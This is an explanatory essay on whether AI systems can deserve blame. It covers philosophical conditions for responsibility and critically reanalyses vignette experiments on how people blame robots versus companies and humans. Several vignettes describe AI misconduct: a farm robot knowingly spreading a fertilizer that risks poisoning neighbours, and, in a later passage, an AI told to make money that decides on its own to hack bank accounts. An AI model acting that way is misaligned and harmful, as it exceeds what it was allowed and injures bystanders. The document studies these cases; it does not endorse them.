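# Concepts, theory of mind and emotion as grounds for holding AI systems responsible

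## What it means to hold an agent responsible

An agent is morally responsible when it is a proper target of praise or blame for what it does. Ordinary adults qualify, but on the usual view toddlers, animals and machines do not. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, however, now act in ways that no person chose in detail, and sometimes they do harm. For about twenty years philosophers, lawyers and psychologists have argued over whether a machine could itself deserve blame, and which features of its mind, if it has one, would make it blameworthy.

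In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, the philosophers Kneer and Stuart (2021) invented a case to find out whether ordinary people would blame a robot, the company that uses it, or nobody. A farming company, Shill & Co., leaves the running of its potato fields to an AI-driven robot called Jarvis. Jarvis has the information that a new fertilizer carries a 20% risk of polluting the groundwater, which could harm people living nearby, and spreads it anyway. The fertilizer pollutes the groundwater and many people fall seriously ill.

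### Causing harm, acting wrongly, being to blame

Anything that helps bring about an outcome has some causal responsibility for it, so Jarvis and the fertilizer both caused the poisoning. Matthew Talbert, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion. If she had no reason to expect the explosion, she still caused it, but it is doubtful that she deserves blame. A young child can also cause serious damage without being the kind of agent it is appropriate to blame.

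An agent can act wrongly without being to blame, because blame is a judgement of the agent and not only of the act. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because someone else mislabelled the bottle has acted wrongly, but she has what philosophers call an excuse, a consideration that blocks blame for a wrong act. Calling an act wrong still presupposes an agent, since nobody calls a landslide wrong. Participants in Kneer and Stuart's experiment were willing to call a robot's act wrong even when the robot was a simple one, which they blamed far less than its cleverer versions.

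Being responsible also differs from being held responsible. People hold one another responsible through what the philosopher P. F. Strawson, in his 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", called the reactive attitudes: resentment, indignation, gratitude and guilt. These are responses to the will behind an act. An injury hurts as much when it is accidental as when it is inflicted out of contempt, but resentment is reasonable only in the second case. The attitudes can also be misplaced. A man who shouts at his printer is in a sense holding it responsible, although the printer is not responsible for anything.

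### Control and knowledge

Aristotle held that praise and blame apply to voluntary acts, and that an act is voluntary when it originates in the agent and the agent is aware of what he is doing. Most philosophers still accept some version of these two requirements, which they call the control condition and the epistemic (or knowledge) condition.

One worry is that Jarvis lacks control because it only does what its program and data make it do. The same worry arises for people. If the past and the laws of nature fix every event, they fix every human decision too. Compatibilists think that people can still be responsible, and their best-known argument is a story that Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and can interfere with Jones's deliberation to make sure that he does. Jones does it on his own, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise,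 yet he seems responsible. Critics doubt that Black could be certain what Jones would do unless determinism were true. If it were, anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility would not grant that Jones is responsible.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built the most influential modern account of control on cases like this one. On their view, an agent controls an act when the psychological process behind it is the agent's own and responds to reasons. A hypnotised person lacks this control because they would do the same thing whatever reasons there were. The process need not respond to every good reason, but it must respond in an understandable pattern and to at least some moral reasons. Whether Jarvis passes this test depends partly on what the robot would have done if the facts had been different. If a fall in the potato price would have stopped it from using the fertilizer,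 but a 90% risk of poisoning the neighbours would not, then Jarvis responds to reasons, but not to the ones that matter for blame.

Some philosophers set a stronger requirement, which Chandra Sripada calls "ultimate" control in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* (2025). An agent must have a say over its own aims, whereas a machine's aims are installed by its designer. The modest version of this requirement is only that the agent can criticise and revise its aims. The severe version is that each aim must come from the agent's own earlier choices, which must themselves have come from earlier choices, without end. No human meets the severe version, so it cannot distinguish Jarvis from a farmer.

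The knowledge condition has more parts than its name suggests. Fernando Rudy-Hiller, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), works through the case of John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. Mary falls and breaks her arm. Before blaming John one might want him to have been aware of four things:

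- what he was doing, under the right description (he may have taken the button for a light switch);
- the moral significance of doing it;
- the likely consequences;
- that he had an alternative, such as leaving the button alone.

Philosophers dispute almost every item. On moral significance, some say John must believe that his act is wrong, while others say he need only be aware of what makes it wrong, namely that it will hurt Mary. This matters for machines because, if the second group is right, Jarvis would not need any notion of right and wrong. It would only need to understand that the fertilizer may make people ill. On consequences, some say John must foresee a broken arm, while others say he need only foresee that somebody might get hurt.

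The condition also does not strictly require knowledge. Rudy-Hiller repeats an example from Gideon Rosen in which a man poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist who is notorious for passing off sugar as arsenic. The husband had no good reason to trust the chemist, so he did not know that the powder was arsenic. But he correctly believed that it was, and he is as guilty as if he had known. For Jarvis, then, it may be enough to ask whether the robot has anything that counts as a belief about the risk.

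Ignorance normally excuses an agent, unless the ignorance is the agent's own fault. John has a poor excuse if he ignored a warning sign above the button. Shill & Co. would also have a poor excuse if it bought the fertilizer without reading the safety information.

### Levels of guilty mind

Criminal lawyers have had to make the knowledge condition precise enough for juries. Most crimes require *mens rea*, a guilty state of mind. The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute drafted for US state legislatures, defines four levels of it. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, these were meant to replace older words like "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning. The table uses a human farmhand in place of Jarvis.

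| Level, from most to least culpable | State of mind towards the harm | The farmhand |
|---|---|---|
| Purposely | Causing the harm is the person's conscious object | Spreads the fertilizer in order to poison the neighbours |
| Knowingly | The person is aware that the harm is practically certain | Wants a good crop, and is practically certain that the wells will go bad |
| Recklessly | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Has read that the risk is 20%, has no good enough reason to run it, and goes ahead |
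| Negligently | The person is unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it | Never reads the warning on the sack |

A person is reckless only if four conditions are met. The person must be aware of the risk. The risk must be substantial, though the Code sets no numerical threshold. It must also be unjustifiable, because people often take serious risks for good reasons. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* gives the standard example of a surgeon, taken from the Code's Reporter. Finally, disregarding the risk must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation, given the purpose of the act and what the actor knew.

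A one-in-five chance of poisoning a neighbourhood's water looks substantial, and it is hard to see how a potato crop could justify it. Kneer and Stuart leave justification out of their shorter formula, which requires only knowing about a substantial risk and acting anyway.

Kneer and Stuart chose recklessness because it sets a low bar for a guilty mind but still requires awareness of the risk. A jury can convict someone of negligence for a risk he never noticed if a reasonable person would have noticed it. That standard is awkward to apply to machines. Kneer and Stuart point out that it makes little sense to tell a toaster it should have known better than to start a fire. They doubt that a toddler can be reckless, while an adolescent playing with matches plainly can. The question is where Jarvis falls between the toaster and the adolescent. The Code also treats recklessness as the default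 minimum, so negligence is not enough when a statute names no mental state.

The Code's "person" covers human beings and, where relevant, corporations, so Shill & Co. could stand trial under it but Jarvis could not. Legislatures can also impose liability without a guilty mind, which is one reason legal liability is a poor guide to moral blame. The four levels are useful here as a well-developed vocabulary for describing how a mind can relate to a harm.

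### Attributability, answerability, accountability

Philosophers also disagree about whether "responsible" means one thing. Gary Watson distinguished attributability from accountability, and David Shoemaker later added answerability.

Behaviour is attributable to an agent when it shows something about the agent's character. If a man tips generously only when his date is watching, you think less of him for being stingy the rest of the time, though he owes you no apology. A head teacher who gives the last place in a class to one child and turns another away is answerable for her decision. The disappointed family can ask why she judged as she did and expect reasons, even if the decision was fair. A neighbour who borrows your car, dents it and returns it without a word is accountable. You resent what he did, and you expect him to apologise and pay for the damage.

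Blame in the full sense belongs with accountability. Watson thought accountability raises questions of fairness that attributability does not, because holding people accountable exposes them to demands and to adverse treatment when they fail to meet them. A terrible upbringing might soften our demands on someone without changing our view of his character. Attributionists reject this view of blame and hold that an agent is open to blame for an act simply because it reflects the agent's own judgments.

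A machine could easily be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. An AI system that prints out the grounds for a decision does at least part of what the head teacher has to do, but that doesn't settle whether anyone could sensibly resent it.

### The four capacities, and two kinds of consciousness

An agent can meet the conditions of control and knowledge, broadly interpreted, without being responsible. Sripada describes an AI agent that has learned to play the video game Space Invaders. It adapts its moves to the situation and selects them using information about what works, so it could arguably meet both conditions. Yet nobody thinks it deserves praise for saving the Earth's cities. Four candidates for what the agent lacks recur in the debate about blaming machines, and all four appear in Kneer and Stuart's descriptions of Jarvis.

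To have a concept is to be able to think about a kind of thing as such and to combine that thought with others in new ways. A smoke alarm responds to smoke, but it cannot think that smoke might trouble the asthmatic man upstairs. The simplest Jarvis has the concepts POTATO, DOLLAR and YIELD (written in capitals by convention) but lacks POLLUTION and HUMAN HEALTH.

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and feelings to others and to predict from these what they will do. You use it when you expect a friend to look for her keys where she left them, even though you have since moved them. Kneer and Stuart describe a robot with theory of mind as one that forms hypotheses about what people are thinking and checks these against what it observes.

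Language here means the ability to converse, that is, to follow what someone says and give a relevant reply. A warning light conveys information, but it cannot answer questions about why it came on.

Emotion-like states are internal states that serve some of the functions of an emotion, whether or not the agent feels anything. Kneer and Stuart take theirs from epigenetic robotics. The most advanced version of their Jarvis learns "distress" by association with a low battery or an overheating motor, and "flourishing" by association with homeostasis, a stable balance in its internal processes.

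The phrase "whether or not the agent feels anything" concerns one of two senses of the word "conscious". When you burn your hand, it stings, and there is something it is like for you to be in that state. This felt side is phenomenal consciousness. You can also use the information that your hand is burnt to decide to run it under the tap, remember to avoid the stove and tell someone what happened. A state is access conscious when its content is available for reasoning, memory and report. In people the two usually occur together, but a machine might have access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness. The 20% figure could be available to all of Jarvis's planning without Jarvis feeling anything.

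Writers who say that responsibility requires consciousness sometimes mean something other than felt experience. Sripada reports an influential view that consciousness matters because it spreads information widely through the mind, so that a person's whole outlook can influence what she does. On this view, we excuse a sleepwalker because his mind does not spread information in this way. This is close to the access sense of consciousness. The Code refers to a person who "consciously disregards" a risk, but its definition does not make clear which sense is meant.

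### When people blame machines, and when they would be right to

Holding AI systems responsible raises two questions that are easy to confuse: when people do blame machines, which is descriptive, and when they would be right to, which is normative.

Surveys and vignette experiments, in which people judge short stories that differ only in the factor under test, answer the descriptive question of how people assign responsibility. They do not by themselves answer the normative question of how people should assign it. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) found that people blamed AI systems and humans to similar degrees for the same bail decisions, but noted that many philosophers think blaming a machine is inappropriate. The public may be mistaken, the philosophers may be, or the two groups may mean different things by blame, and surveying more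 people would not settle which.

Answering the normative question requires an argument that some capacity matters for blame, and then evidence about who or what has it. That evidence can come from people who have one capacity but lack another, and from tests of AI systems. Sripada makes the same distinction in research on humans, between studies of how people judge responsibility and studies of the mechanisms that produce action.

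Philosophical accounts of responsibility are not fully separate from folk judgments about it, because philosophers test their principles against their reactions to particular cases, and those reactions are a kind of folk judgment. Anyone who follows Strawson in putting the reactive attitudes at the centre of responsibility will give ordinary practice even more weight. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, argue that much of the recent dispute over AI stems from this older disagreement about how much the reactive attitudes should count. Even so, a practice can have standards that its participants sometimes fail to meet, as the man with the printer does.

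### The responsibility gap

Whether an AI agent can be held responsible matters in practice because there may be nobody else to blame. Medsker and Virmani (2026) observe in *The accountability vacuum* that AI agents already delete databases and advise patients. Traditionally, the operator answers for a machine that works to specification and the manufacturer for one that does not. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines break this arrangement, because they change their own rules in use and neither party can predict the result. He imagined a robot pet that learns to save battery power by galloping and runs into a small child. If nobody had enough control over the galloping, nobody can justly be blamed, and society must either give up such machines or live with a gap. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines the gap as a mismatch between the amount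 of responsibility that leading theories can assign and the amount that robust intuitions require. A storm leaves no gap because no one reasonably expects a culprit, but Jarvis might well leave one, since a farmhand who took the same risk would clearly be at fault. Some philosophers deny that such gaps exist, or think that designers and users can close them by taking responsibility for what they deploy. The second approach is harder to apply when an AI agent has no identifiable owner, and for that case *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends finding ways to hold the agent itself accountable. Kneer and Stuart worry instead that the public may blame the robot so readily that the company behind it gets off lightly.

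## The experiment that varied a robot's concepts, theory of mind and emotions

By 2021 several studies had found that people are willing to blame machines, but it was unclear why. Kneer and Stuart suspected that people blame a machine when they think it capable of a guilty mind. Earlier stories, including their own, had described the machine in ways that suggested something close to a human agent, so readers may have assumed it had mental abilities that the stories never mentioned. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* they specified what the robot, Jarvis, could and couldn't do, and varied these abilities between groups of readers.

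### Three robots, two endings, six questions

Kneer and Stuart recruited 374 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and excluded anyone who failed an attention test or a comprehension check. Each of the remaining 347 read one randomly chosen version of the story. Kneer and Stuart call their three robots unsophisticated, semi-sophisticated and sophisticated, but the labels simple, social and emotional are easier to tell apart.

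| | Simple | Social | Emotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| POTATO, DOLLAR, YIELD | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| POLLUTION, HUMAN HEALTH | No | Yes | Yes |
| Language | Limited interaction only | Yes | Yes |
| Theory of mind | No | Yes | Yes |
| Learned analogues of emotion | No | No | Yes |

The story also had two endings, the poisoning and one in which nobody is harmed. Three robots and two endings make six stories, with about 58 readers each. In all six, Jarvis is aware of a 20% chance of pollution and uses the fertilizer anyway.

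Readers then answered six questions on seven-point scales. Three were about whether Jarvis knew that the fertilizer would put local people's health at risk, whether it was wrong for Jarvis to use it, and how much blame Jarvis deserved. Kneer and Stuart treated the answer about knowledge as a measure of recklessness, because Jarvis uses the fertilizer in every story. The other three were about whether Shill & Co. knew that using Jarvis would put people's health at risk, whether it was wrong for the company to have Jarvis manage the fields, and how much blame the company deserved for doing so.

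### How readers rated the robot

Readers rated the simple robot far lower than the other two for both recklessness and blame. Their ratings of the social robot and the emotional one did not differ significantly. The table shows how changing the robot affected each of the six ratings.

| Rating | Jarvis | Shill & Co. |
|---|---|---|
| Recklessness | partial η² = .347, p < .001 | partial η² = .036, p = .002 |
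| Wrongness | partial η² = .003, p = .622 | partial η² = .071, p < .001 |
| Blame | partial η² = .131, p < .001 | partial η² = .017, p = .055 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the version of the robot had no effect. Psychologists usually call a result significant when p is below .05. But a tiny effect can be significant in a big enough sample, so a p-value is a poor guide to the size of an effect.

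Partial eta squared (partial η²) measures size. People who read the same story still disagree: one gives Jarvis a 2 for blame and another gives it a 6. The question is how much of the variation in ratings goes with the version of the robot and how much is disagreement of this kind. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the formula, which for this experiment is

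partial η² = SS(version) / (SS(version) + SS(error))

SS stands for "sum of squares", a standard measure of variation. SS(version) is larger when the three robots' average ratings differ more, and SS(error) is larger when people who read the same story disagree more. A value of 0 would mean the three robots had the same average rating, and a value of 1 would mean everyone who read the same story gave the same rating.

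Researchers can also compute partial eta squared from F, the statistic that the significance test produces. For blame, F is 25.66. The three versions of the robot give 2 degrees of freedom, because the overall average and two of the group averages determine the third. The error has 341 degrees of freedom, which is the 347 people minus the six groups. Partial η² is therefore (25.66 × 2) / (25.66 × 2 + 341), or .131.

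The usual benchmarks are .01 for a small effect, .06 for a medium one and .14 for a large one. The effect on blame is just below the benchmark for large, and the effect on recklessness is far above it. Lakens recommends these benchmarks only as a last resort, and points on the rating scale are more informative. If the social and emotional robots had the same average, the blame effect of .131 corresponds to a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations between them and the simple robot, and the gap for recklessness is about 1.5. (The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a rating from the average.) The psychologists Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, also had people rate a robot's blame on a seven-point scale, and the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. If the ratings from Kneer and Stuart's readers varied about as much, they gave the simple robot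 about a point and a half less blame than the other two.

Ratings of wrongness did not change significantly with the robot's sophistication. (The text of the paper gives p = .475 for this comparison, but in the table that number is the F value and the p-value is .622.) The same two philosophers later wrote in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) that wrongness had risen with sophistication, which the original paper's table contradicts. In the original paper, they called the lack of change curious because it leaves room for wrong acts for which nobody is to blame.

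A more mundane explanation is that "wrong" can also mean mistaken. Someone who thinks spreading the fertilizer was a bad decision can agree that it was wrong for Jarvis to use it, whatever she thinks about the robot's mind.

Surprisingly, whether the neighbours fell ill or stayed healthy made no significant difference overall to any of the three ratings of Jarvis. The effect of the robot's version on recklessness ratings did vary with the outcome, but so slightly (partial η² = .03) that Kneer and Stuart set it aside.

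### Did blame move from the company to the robot?

Kneer and Stuart conclude that people shift blame from a company to the robot it uses as the robot becomes more sophisticated. The evidence that people blame cleverer robots more is much stronger than the evidence that they blame the company less. If they do blame the company less, a company could protect itself by advertising how clever its robots are.

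Readers judged the company less reckless, and its use of Jarvis less wrong, when the robot was social or emotional. But the claim is about blame, and the difference in blame narrowly missed significance (p = .055). This doesn't show that blame for the company stayed the same. If the whole difference lies between the simple robot and the other two, the best estimate is that blame dropped by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, perhaps half a point on the scale, though the true drop could easily be zero. No company rating differed significantly between the social robot and the emotional one, so nothing suggests that the company's blame keeps falling as its robots improve.

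Even if the drop is real, the blame didn't necessarily go to the robot. Readers were judging the company's decision to have Jarvis manage the fields, and putting a robot with no notion of human health in charge of chemicals is a worse decision than choosing a more capable one. Similarly, a farmer who lets a ten-year-old drive the tractor does something worse than one who hires a trained driver, even if neither driver crashes and there is no blame to pass on.

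Dawtry and Callan found that people can blame a robot more without blaming the humans around it less. In one of their studies, 282 people read about an armed military robot that fired its machine gun during a raid, after which soldiers found a fatally injured girl. The robot was more sophisticated in some versions than in others. Readers blamed the more sophisticated robot more (3.53 points versus 2.95), but their blame for the humans did not differ significantly. The commanding officer got 5.02 points with the more sophisticated robot and 5.03 with the other, and the technical operator got 4.73 and 4.90. The story and robots differed from Kneer and Stuart's, so the study doesn't refute theirs, but it makes the idea that blaming a robot more means blaming humans less look less plausible.

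A better test of transfer is to compare how people divide fault before and after they lose the option of blaming the AI. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) uses this method with mock jurors.

### Why theory of mind?

Kneer and Stuart argue that people will call a machine reckless and blame it only if they think it has theory of mind. They offer three hypotheses about why the threshold should lie there.

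One argument is that an agent doesn't really know that it might harm humans unless it also knows what harm is, or what humans are. Another is that we want to avoid risks because they may end in harm. An agent with no understanding of human mental life, such as what pain is, can't fully grasp harm, so it can't fully grasp risk. The last is that blame is a kind of social feedback, which may only make sense when its target could have a social relationship with us.

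All three hypotheses are plausible, but only the one about risk clearly requires theory of mind. Knowing what harm and humans are seems to depend on having concepts, and the social robot has POLLUTION and HUMAN HEALTH, which the simple robot lacks. Being a candidate for a social relationship depends at least partly on being able to talk, and the social robot has language too. Kneer and Stuart added the concepts, language and theory of mind in a single step, so any one of them, or two together, could have produced the whole difference in the ratings. They write that theory of mind was the more important addition, but their data don't support this over the alternatives.

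The hypothesis about social feedback also doesn't explain the largest change, which was in the rating of the robot's knowledge. It explains why people would withhold blame from a robot they can't relate to, but not why they would think the robot didn't know about the danger.

People may also simply blame whichever robot sounds cleverer, regardless of its particular capacities. Dawtry and Callan's two military robots differed in things like their sensors, their ability to recognise objects and track targets, and how closely a human supervised them. None of these is theory of mind, yet readers blamed the more sophisticated robot more, by about a third of a standard deviation. The difference in Kneer and Stuart's experiment was roughly 0.8 standard deviations, so the capacities they added may have had an additional effect, but part of that larger difference could still come from the robot sounding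 more impressive.

### A robot that is aware of pollution without the concept

The simple Jarvis lacks the concept POLLUTION, but the story describes it as aware of a 20% chance that the fertilizer will pollute the groundwater. Some readers may have taken "aware" to mean only that the robot's data included this figure. Others may have decided that Jarvis knew about pollution after all. Whether an agent can know about a risk without having the relevant concept is a philosophical question, and readers probably answered it differently.

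The question about recklessness makes this worse because it asked whether Jarvis knew that people's *health* was at risk. People who read about the simple robot had just learned that it doesn't operate with the concept HUMAN HEALTH, so they could answer "no" by remembering the description. Some of the very large effect on recklessness may therefore reflect reading comprehension rather than how people see the minds of machines.

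The effect on blame is better evidence, because readers assigned less blame to a robot without these concepts without being told in the story how much blame such a robot deserves.

Kneer and Stuart go further and say that blame depends strongly on recklessness. Their evidence is that both ratings were lower for the simple robot. They don't report whether the individual readers who thought Jarvis knew more also blamed it more, which would be a more direct test. Dawtry and Callan did compare individual ratings in their military study. People who saw more agency in the robot, such as planning and self-control, tended to blame it more, with a moderate correlation of .39. This fits Kneer and Stuart's hypothesis, though agency is broader than knowing about a risk.

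### How much the null result for emotion can show

Adding emotions to the social robot made no significant difference to recklessness or blame. Kneer and Stuart suggest that the social robot may already have had everything it needed to count as blameworthy. How well the result supports this explanation depends on how small an effect their experiment could have detected.

About 116 people read about each robot. Researchers conventionally want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For a comparison between two groups of n people each, the smallest difference that meets this standard, in standard deviations, is approximately

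d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With n = 116, d is 0.37. If the standard deviation is again the one from Dawtry and Callan, a d of 0.37 is about two thirds of a point on the seven-point scale.

In practice the experiment was less sensitive than this, because Kneer and Stuart used a Bonferroni correction. Each additional comparison adds another chance of a false positive, so the correction sets a stricter threshold for each one. Three robots give three pairs to compare, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.39 and the smallest detectable difference to 0.42 standard deviations, or about three quarters of a point.

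The experiment can rule out a large effect of emotion on blame but not a modest one. Kneer and Stuart would almost certainly have noticed if emotions had added as much blame as the whole step from the simple robot to the social one. But an experiment like theirs would miss an increase of a third of a point (0.2 standard deviations, which counts as a small effect) more than four times out of five. Their corrected p-values for the two comparisons were above .236, but a Bonferroni correction usually multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, so an uncorrected value could have been as low as .08, much closer to the .05 threshold.

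Besides the sample size, another difficulty is that none of the six questions asked whether Jarvis felt anything, so it is unclear whether describing emotions changed what readers believed about its feelings. They may have assumed that any robot able to chat and understand people also has feelings. Stuart and Kneer raised a similar concern in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, where they suspected that readers imagined futuristic, humanlike machines. Or readers may have refused to accept that a robot with a low battery is in anything like distress. In another of Dawtry and Callan's studies, 143 people rated how capable of feeling various robots and ordinary machines were, and placed both near the bottom of the scale. In either case, readers would have seen the social and emotional robots as much the same, and similar ratings would be little evidence about whether emotion matters for blame.

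The experiment also tested emotion only in a robot that already had the other capacities, so it does not show what people would think of a robot that could be distressed but could not tell what others were thinking.

### A design that would separate the four features

To find out which feature matters, researchers would need a full factorial design, in which the stories cover every combination of features being present or absent. With four features (the two extra concepts taken together, language, theory of mind and emotion-like states), this makes 16 robots. For example, one has only the concepts, while another converses and understands what people are thinking but has no concept of pollution or human health.

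To measure the effect of theory of mind, researchers would compare the average rating of the eight robots that have it with the average of the eight that don't. Each of the other features is equally common in both groups, so its average effect cancels out. Researchers could then regroup the same ratings to measure the effect of each other feature, such as language. Because every reader contributes to all four comparisons, the design needs fewer people than sixteen stories might suggest. With the 347 people that Kneer and Stuart had, each comparison would have about 173 people on each side and could detect a difference of 0.30 standard deviations, compared with 0.37 in the original design (before any correction for multiple comparisons). With 800 people, or fifty per robot, it could detect a difference of 0.2.

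Effects that depend on a combination of capacities are harder to detect. For example, concepts may matter only in a robot that also has theory of mind. To test this, researchers would measure the effect of concepts separately among robots with and without theory of mind, then compare the two effects. The difference between them is harder to estimate precisely than a single effect averaged over all the robots. With 800 people, the experiment could only detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and detecting a difference of 0.2 would take 3,200 people.

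Kneer and Stuart's three hypotheses would then make different predictions:

| Hypothesis | Feature that should matter most | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| An agent can't know it may harm humans unless it knows what harm and humans are | Concepts | Recklessness goes up, and blame goes up with it |
| An agent can't grasp risk without understanding human mental life | Theory of mind | Recklessness goes up, and blame goes up with it, perhaps only in robots that also have the concepts |
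| Blame is feedback for agents we could have a social relationship with | Language or theory of mind | Blame goes up even where recklessness doesn't |

The story would need some changes. It should state that the 20% figure is in the robot's data and avoid the word "aware". It should also describe the robot's emotions only as its own states, because in the original the learning process behind them also lets the robot "grasp" human emotions, which is close to theory of mind. A robot that lacks one of the four features could get an irrelevant ability instead, such as forecasting rain, so that all sixteen robots sound about equally impressive. A few combinations would still be awkward to write. For example, a robot that converses well but has no concept of pollution would have to talk about yields and prices and have nothing to say when someone asked about the wells.

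After giving their ratings, readers should say whether they think Jarvis knows what pollution is, can follow a conversation, understands what people are thinking and feels anything. Their answers would show whether each description had worked. Some readers could also rate Shill & Co. without the chance to blame Jarvis, which could settle whether blame moves from the company to the robot. If it does, these readers should blame the company more than the others do, and the gap should be widest for the robots that the other readers blame most.

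## Other experiments and surveys on blaming machines

The three-version robot study had no human in Jarvis's place, so it could not show whether people blame a robot less than a person for the same act. Stuart and Kneer made that comparison in *Guilty Artificial Minds*. Jarvis again manages the potato fields and uses a polluting fertilizer, but is a human employee in some stories, a subcontracting company in others, and a robot that can make its own decisions in the rest. Jarvis either knows or doesn't know that the fertilizer pollutes the groundwater. Then either the season is dry and many people fall seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertilizer and nobody does. These variations make twelve stories, and each of 513 people in the United States read one.

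### How much it matters that the agent is a machine

The table shows how strongly each factor affected readers' ratings, in partial η².

| Factor | Wrongness | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Jarvis knows about the pollution | .189 | .219 |
| Whether Jarvis is a human, a company or a robot | .001 | .038 |
| Whether anyone falls ill | .018 | .002 |

Knowledge had the largest effect, .219, which means that readers blamed a Jarvis who knew about the pollution roughly one standard deviation more than a Jarvis who didn't. They blamed the human and the company about equally. If the whole .038 effect of agent type comes from the robot, they blamed it about 0.4 standard deviations less than the other two. On these figures, readers blamed a robot that knew about the pollution more than a human who didn't know.

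The experiment also helps with a question that the three-version study left open, which is whether the individual readers who think the robot knew more also blame it more. Among the 181 people who read about the robot, the correlation between the two ratings was .57. Part of this is built in, because some of them had read that Jarvis knew and some that Jarvis didn't, and that one sentence pushes both ratings in the same direction. A partial correlation removes a shared influence of this kind:

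r = (r₁ − r₂ × r₃) / √((1 − r₂²) × (1 − r₃²))

Here r₁ is the correlation of .57. The other two are the correlations of each rating with what the story said about Jarvis's knowledge. I estimated them by taking the square roots of the effect sizes across all 513 readers (.574 and .219), which gives roughly .76 for the knowledge rating and .47 for blame. The formula then gives about .37. This is only an estimate, but it suggests that among people who read the same sentence, those who credited the robot with more knowledge still tended to blame it more. The estimate is also close to the .39 that Dawtry and Callan found between perceived agency and blame.

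The gap in blame between human and machine was wider in a story about a crime. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described an AI system that is asked to make money and decides, without being told to, to hack bank accounts. People rated the AI's blame at 74 out of 100. Another group read a version in which an AI asks a person to make money and the person decides to hack the accounts. They rated the person's blame at 94. When the hacker was only following orders, the gap grew to 40 points, with 47 for the AI and 87 for the human. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as freer to refuse. They recruited the two groups separately, and the second was about seven years older on average, but the age difference is unlikely to explain a 40-point gap.

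People sometimes blame machines more than humans. Stuart and Kneer review several experiments by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which people blamed a robot more than a human for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. In two studies of self-driving cars, people also blamed an AI driver more than a human one for the same accident. Being a machine doesn't seem to consistently raise or lower blame.

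### Did the robot know, or only "know"?

People say a self-driving car "wants" to change lanes when its indicator comes on, though most of them don't think the car wants anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means treating something as if it had beliefs and desires because that is the easiest way to predict what it will do. You could instead take the physical stance and work from the laws of physics and chemistry, or the design stance and work from what each part is for. The design stance is enough to predict that a car will speed up when you press the accelerator, but using it to predict how a self-driving car will move through traffic would take most people far too long.

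Stuart and Kneer suspect that the intentional stance leads people down a "slippery slope", from treating a robot as goal-directed, which it is, to crediting it with a guilty mind and blaming it. In the moderate version of this hypothesis, people do this automatically and would take it back if they stopped to think. In the strong version, they come to believe that the robot really knows and wants things, and they would still believe this on reflection.

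To decide between the versions, Stuart and Kneer showed readers four statements on one screen and asked how far they agreed with each: that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, that he "knew" it (in scare quotes), that he had information that he would, and that he was aware that he would. If people attribute knowledge to a robot only figuratively, they should prefer the scare quotes or "had information" for the robot but not for the human. They showed no such preference (p = .390, partial η² = .004). Stuart and Kneer conclude that people mean the attribution literally, which favours the strong version.

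The test is weaker than it looks. Nobody had to choose between the statements, and readers could agree that Jarvis had information while also thinking that he knew. Readers of the robot story also rated all four statements in nearly the same way. Their ratings of "knew" with and without scare quotes correlated at .97, so many of them may not have noticed the difference or thought it mattered. Half the readers had also just read the sentence "Jarvis knows this", which gave them little reason to doubt that he knew, however loosely they understood the word. Making readers choose between "really knew" and "only had the information" would be a better test.

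An experiment by Jaime Banks, which Stuart and Kneer also review, suggests the opposite. People attributed mental states to a robot as readily as to a human who behaved the same way, but about 60% said no when Banks asked them directly whether the robot had a mind. Some people evidently describe a robot in mental terms without thinking it has a mind.

The scare-quotes test also doesn't show how people come to credit robots with knowledge. The slippery slope hypothesis is a causal claim, so testing it would require discouraging some readers from taking the intentional stance, for instance by explaining how the robot's software works, and seeing whether they blamed the robot less. In an experiment by Shank and DeSanti that included information about the algorithm, perceived mind and blame both went up. Calling the process a slippery slope also presupposes that the robot has no knowledge, which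 no survey of readers can establish.

### Do people blame a robot less when somebody gets hurt?

Harm usually makes people blame humans more, if it has any effect. But in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, readers blamed the robot less when the neighbours fell ill than when the rain saved them. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect. They suggest that when people have been hurt, readers want to find a human who can answer for it, so they play down the robot's guilt and keep looking for one. When no one is hurt, readers don't have this reason to play down the robot's guilt.

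The statistical support for this is weak. The difference was only just significant among readers whose robot knew about the pollution (p = .047) and not significant among those whose robot didn't know (p = .078). Because these were separate groups and the difference was in the same direction in both, the two results together are stronger evidence than either alone (combined p of about .008). But nobody had predicted the effect, and it is one of many comparisons in the paper, some of which would be significant by chance.

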